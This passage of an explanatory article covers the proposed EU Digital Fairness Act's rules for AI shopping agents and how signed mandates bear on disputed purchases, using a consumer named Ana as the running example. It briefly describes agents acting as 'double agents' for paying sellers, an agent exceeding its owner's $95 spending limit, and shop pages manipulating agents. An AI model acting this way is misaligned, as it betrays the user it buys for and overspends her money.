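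William Fry compares this to the duty of loyalty, under which an agent must put its principal first. Spending limits don't provide the same protection, because a checker accepts any order within the limits, even if somebody paid the provider to suggest it. The drawback is that an agent funded by sales commissions might interrupt Ana before every purchase, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading.

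The wording also leaves room for dispute. According to CIOtrends, the law firm Bristows asks whether a commission that the shop pays only after a completed sale counts as payment for "proposing" a contract. It is also unclear whether the interest a shop's own assistant has in selling the shop's products counts as a conflict. If it does, the assistant could never buy from that shop without asking.

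Article 27 deals with contracts in which software acts for both buyer and seller. The shop could supply the legally required information in a machine-readable format and leave out the button telling a customer that her order obliges her to pay. She would receive a readable confirmation afterwards. This would make automated purchases easier, but Ana might not read the terms until after the agent had accepted them.

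A business that broke these rules would commit an unfair commercial practice, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in large cross-border cases. The proposal doesn't specify who pays for a mistaken purchase. Article 2 leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so Irish and Spanish courts could rule differently on the same €139 shoes. Bristows also finds it unclear how the proposal relates to EU rules on payment authorisation. The proposal doesn't specify whether its ban on manipulative design covers a shop page that manipulates the agent instead of the customer.

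### Reactions to the proposal

Supporters and critics have mostly discussed the proposal as a whole. The Commission promises consumers "clear rights" when an AI agent buys for them, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) supports the proposal because it expects clearer guardrails.

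Christoph Busch of the University of Osnabrück calls the articles on agents the most innovative part of the Digital Fairness Act and thinks the duty to disclose payments should keep agents from becoming "double agents". The Commission's impact assessment draws on his research, so he isn't a detached observer. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances but want parts of the text clarified. They leave open whether the Act can give consumers who use AI agents a high level of protection.

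Industry groups are more sceptical about new legislation. A year before the proposal, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that Europe had enough rules and should enforce them more evenly. That argument is stronger for misleading shop pages, which existing law already covers, than for an agent whose provider takes payments from sellers. In *The Digital Fairness Act*, the British trade association techUK criticises the definition of manipulative design as somewhat vague, but it summarises the article on agents without a similar objection.

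The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and Jones Day notes that there is no timetable. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force, which is short for a law that requires so many businesses to redesign their websites, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

### What a signed mandate proves

In both the US and the EU, many disputes will depend on what Ana told her agent. A signed mandate proves that somebody with access to her key approved an exact text. The mandate and AP2's receipts together can show whether the price, shop and date of an order met her conditions.

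Ana's signed mandate may help her bank more than it helps her. Under the US statutes behind Regulations E and Z, the bank or card issuer has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. If Ana denies having allowed a $95 order, the bank can use the mandate to prove that she did. If the order was for $139, the mandate proves that the agent exceeded her limit, but the bank may still not owe her a refund. The commentaries to both regulations hold a customer liable when someone she entrusted with the card exceeds the authority she gave. The mandate is more useful to her in a claim against the wallet or the agent's provider, which promised to keep to the limit.

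The signature doesn't show who held the phone or what they saw and read. Mondaq warns providers that a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough, and that the record should establish what the customer reviewed, when and under what conditions. A provider could save the exact screen along with the signature, though this would not show whether the customer read it carefully.

A mandate also does not settle everything the agent decided within it, as in the example of the reordered printer toner. According to the Mondaq article that gives this example, a purchase is fairly straightforward when the user picks the product, the shop and the price and the software only completes the checkout.

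Ana's evidence therefore depends on which kind of mandate she signed. If she approved a finished order for one pair in size 7, she will struggle to claim that she wanted size 8. If she signed only her general limits, the agent chose the size, and the mandate doesn't show what she asked for, though her original message might. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to keep their instructions to the agent along with their spending limits and receipts. If Ana wrote "size 8, and only if I can return them", that message could be the deciding evidence in her claim against the provider, so she should save her own copy of the chat.
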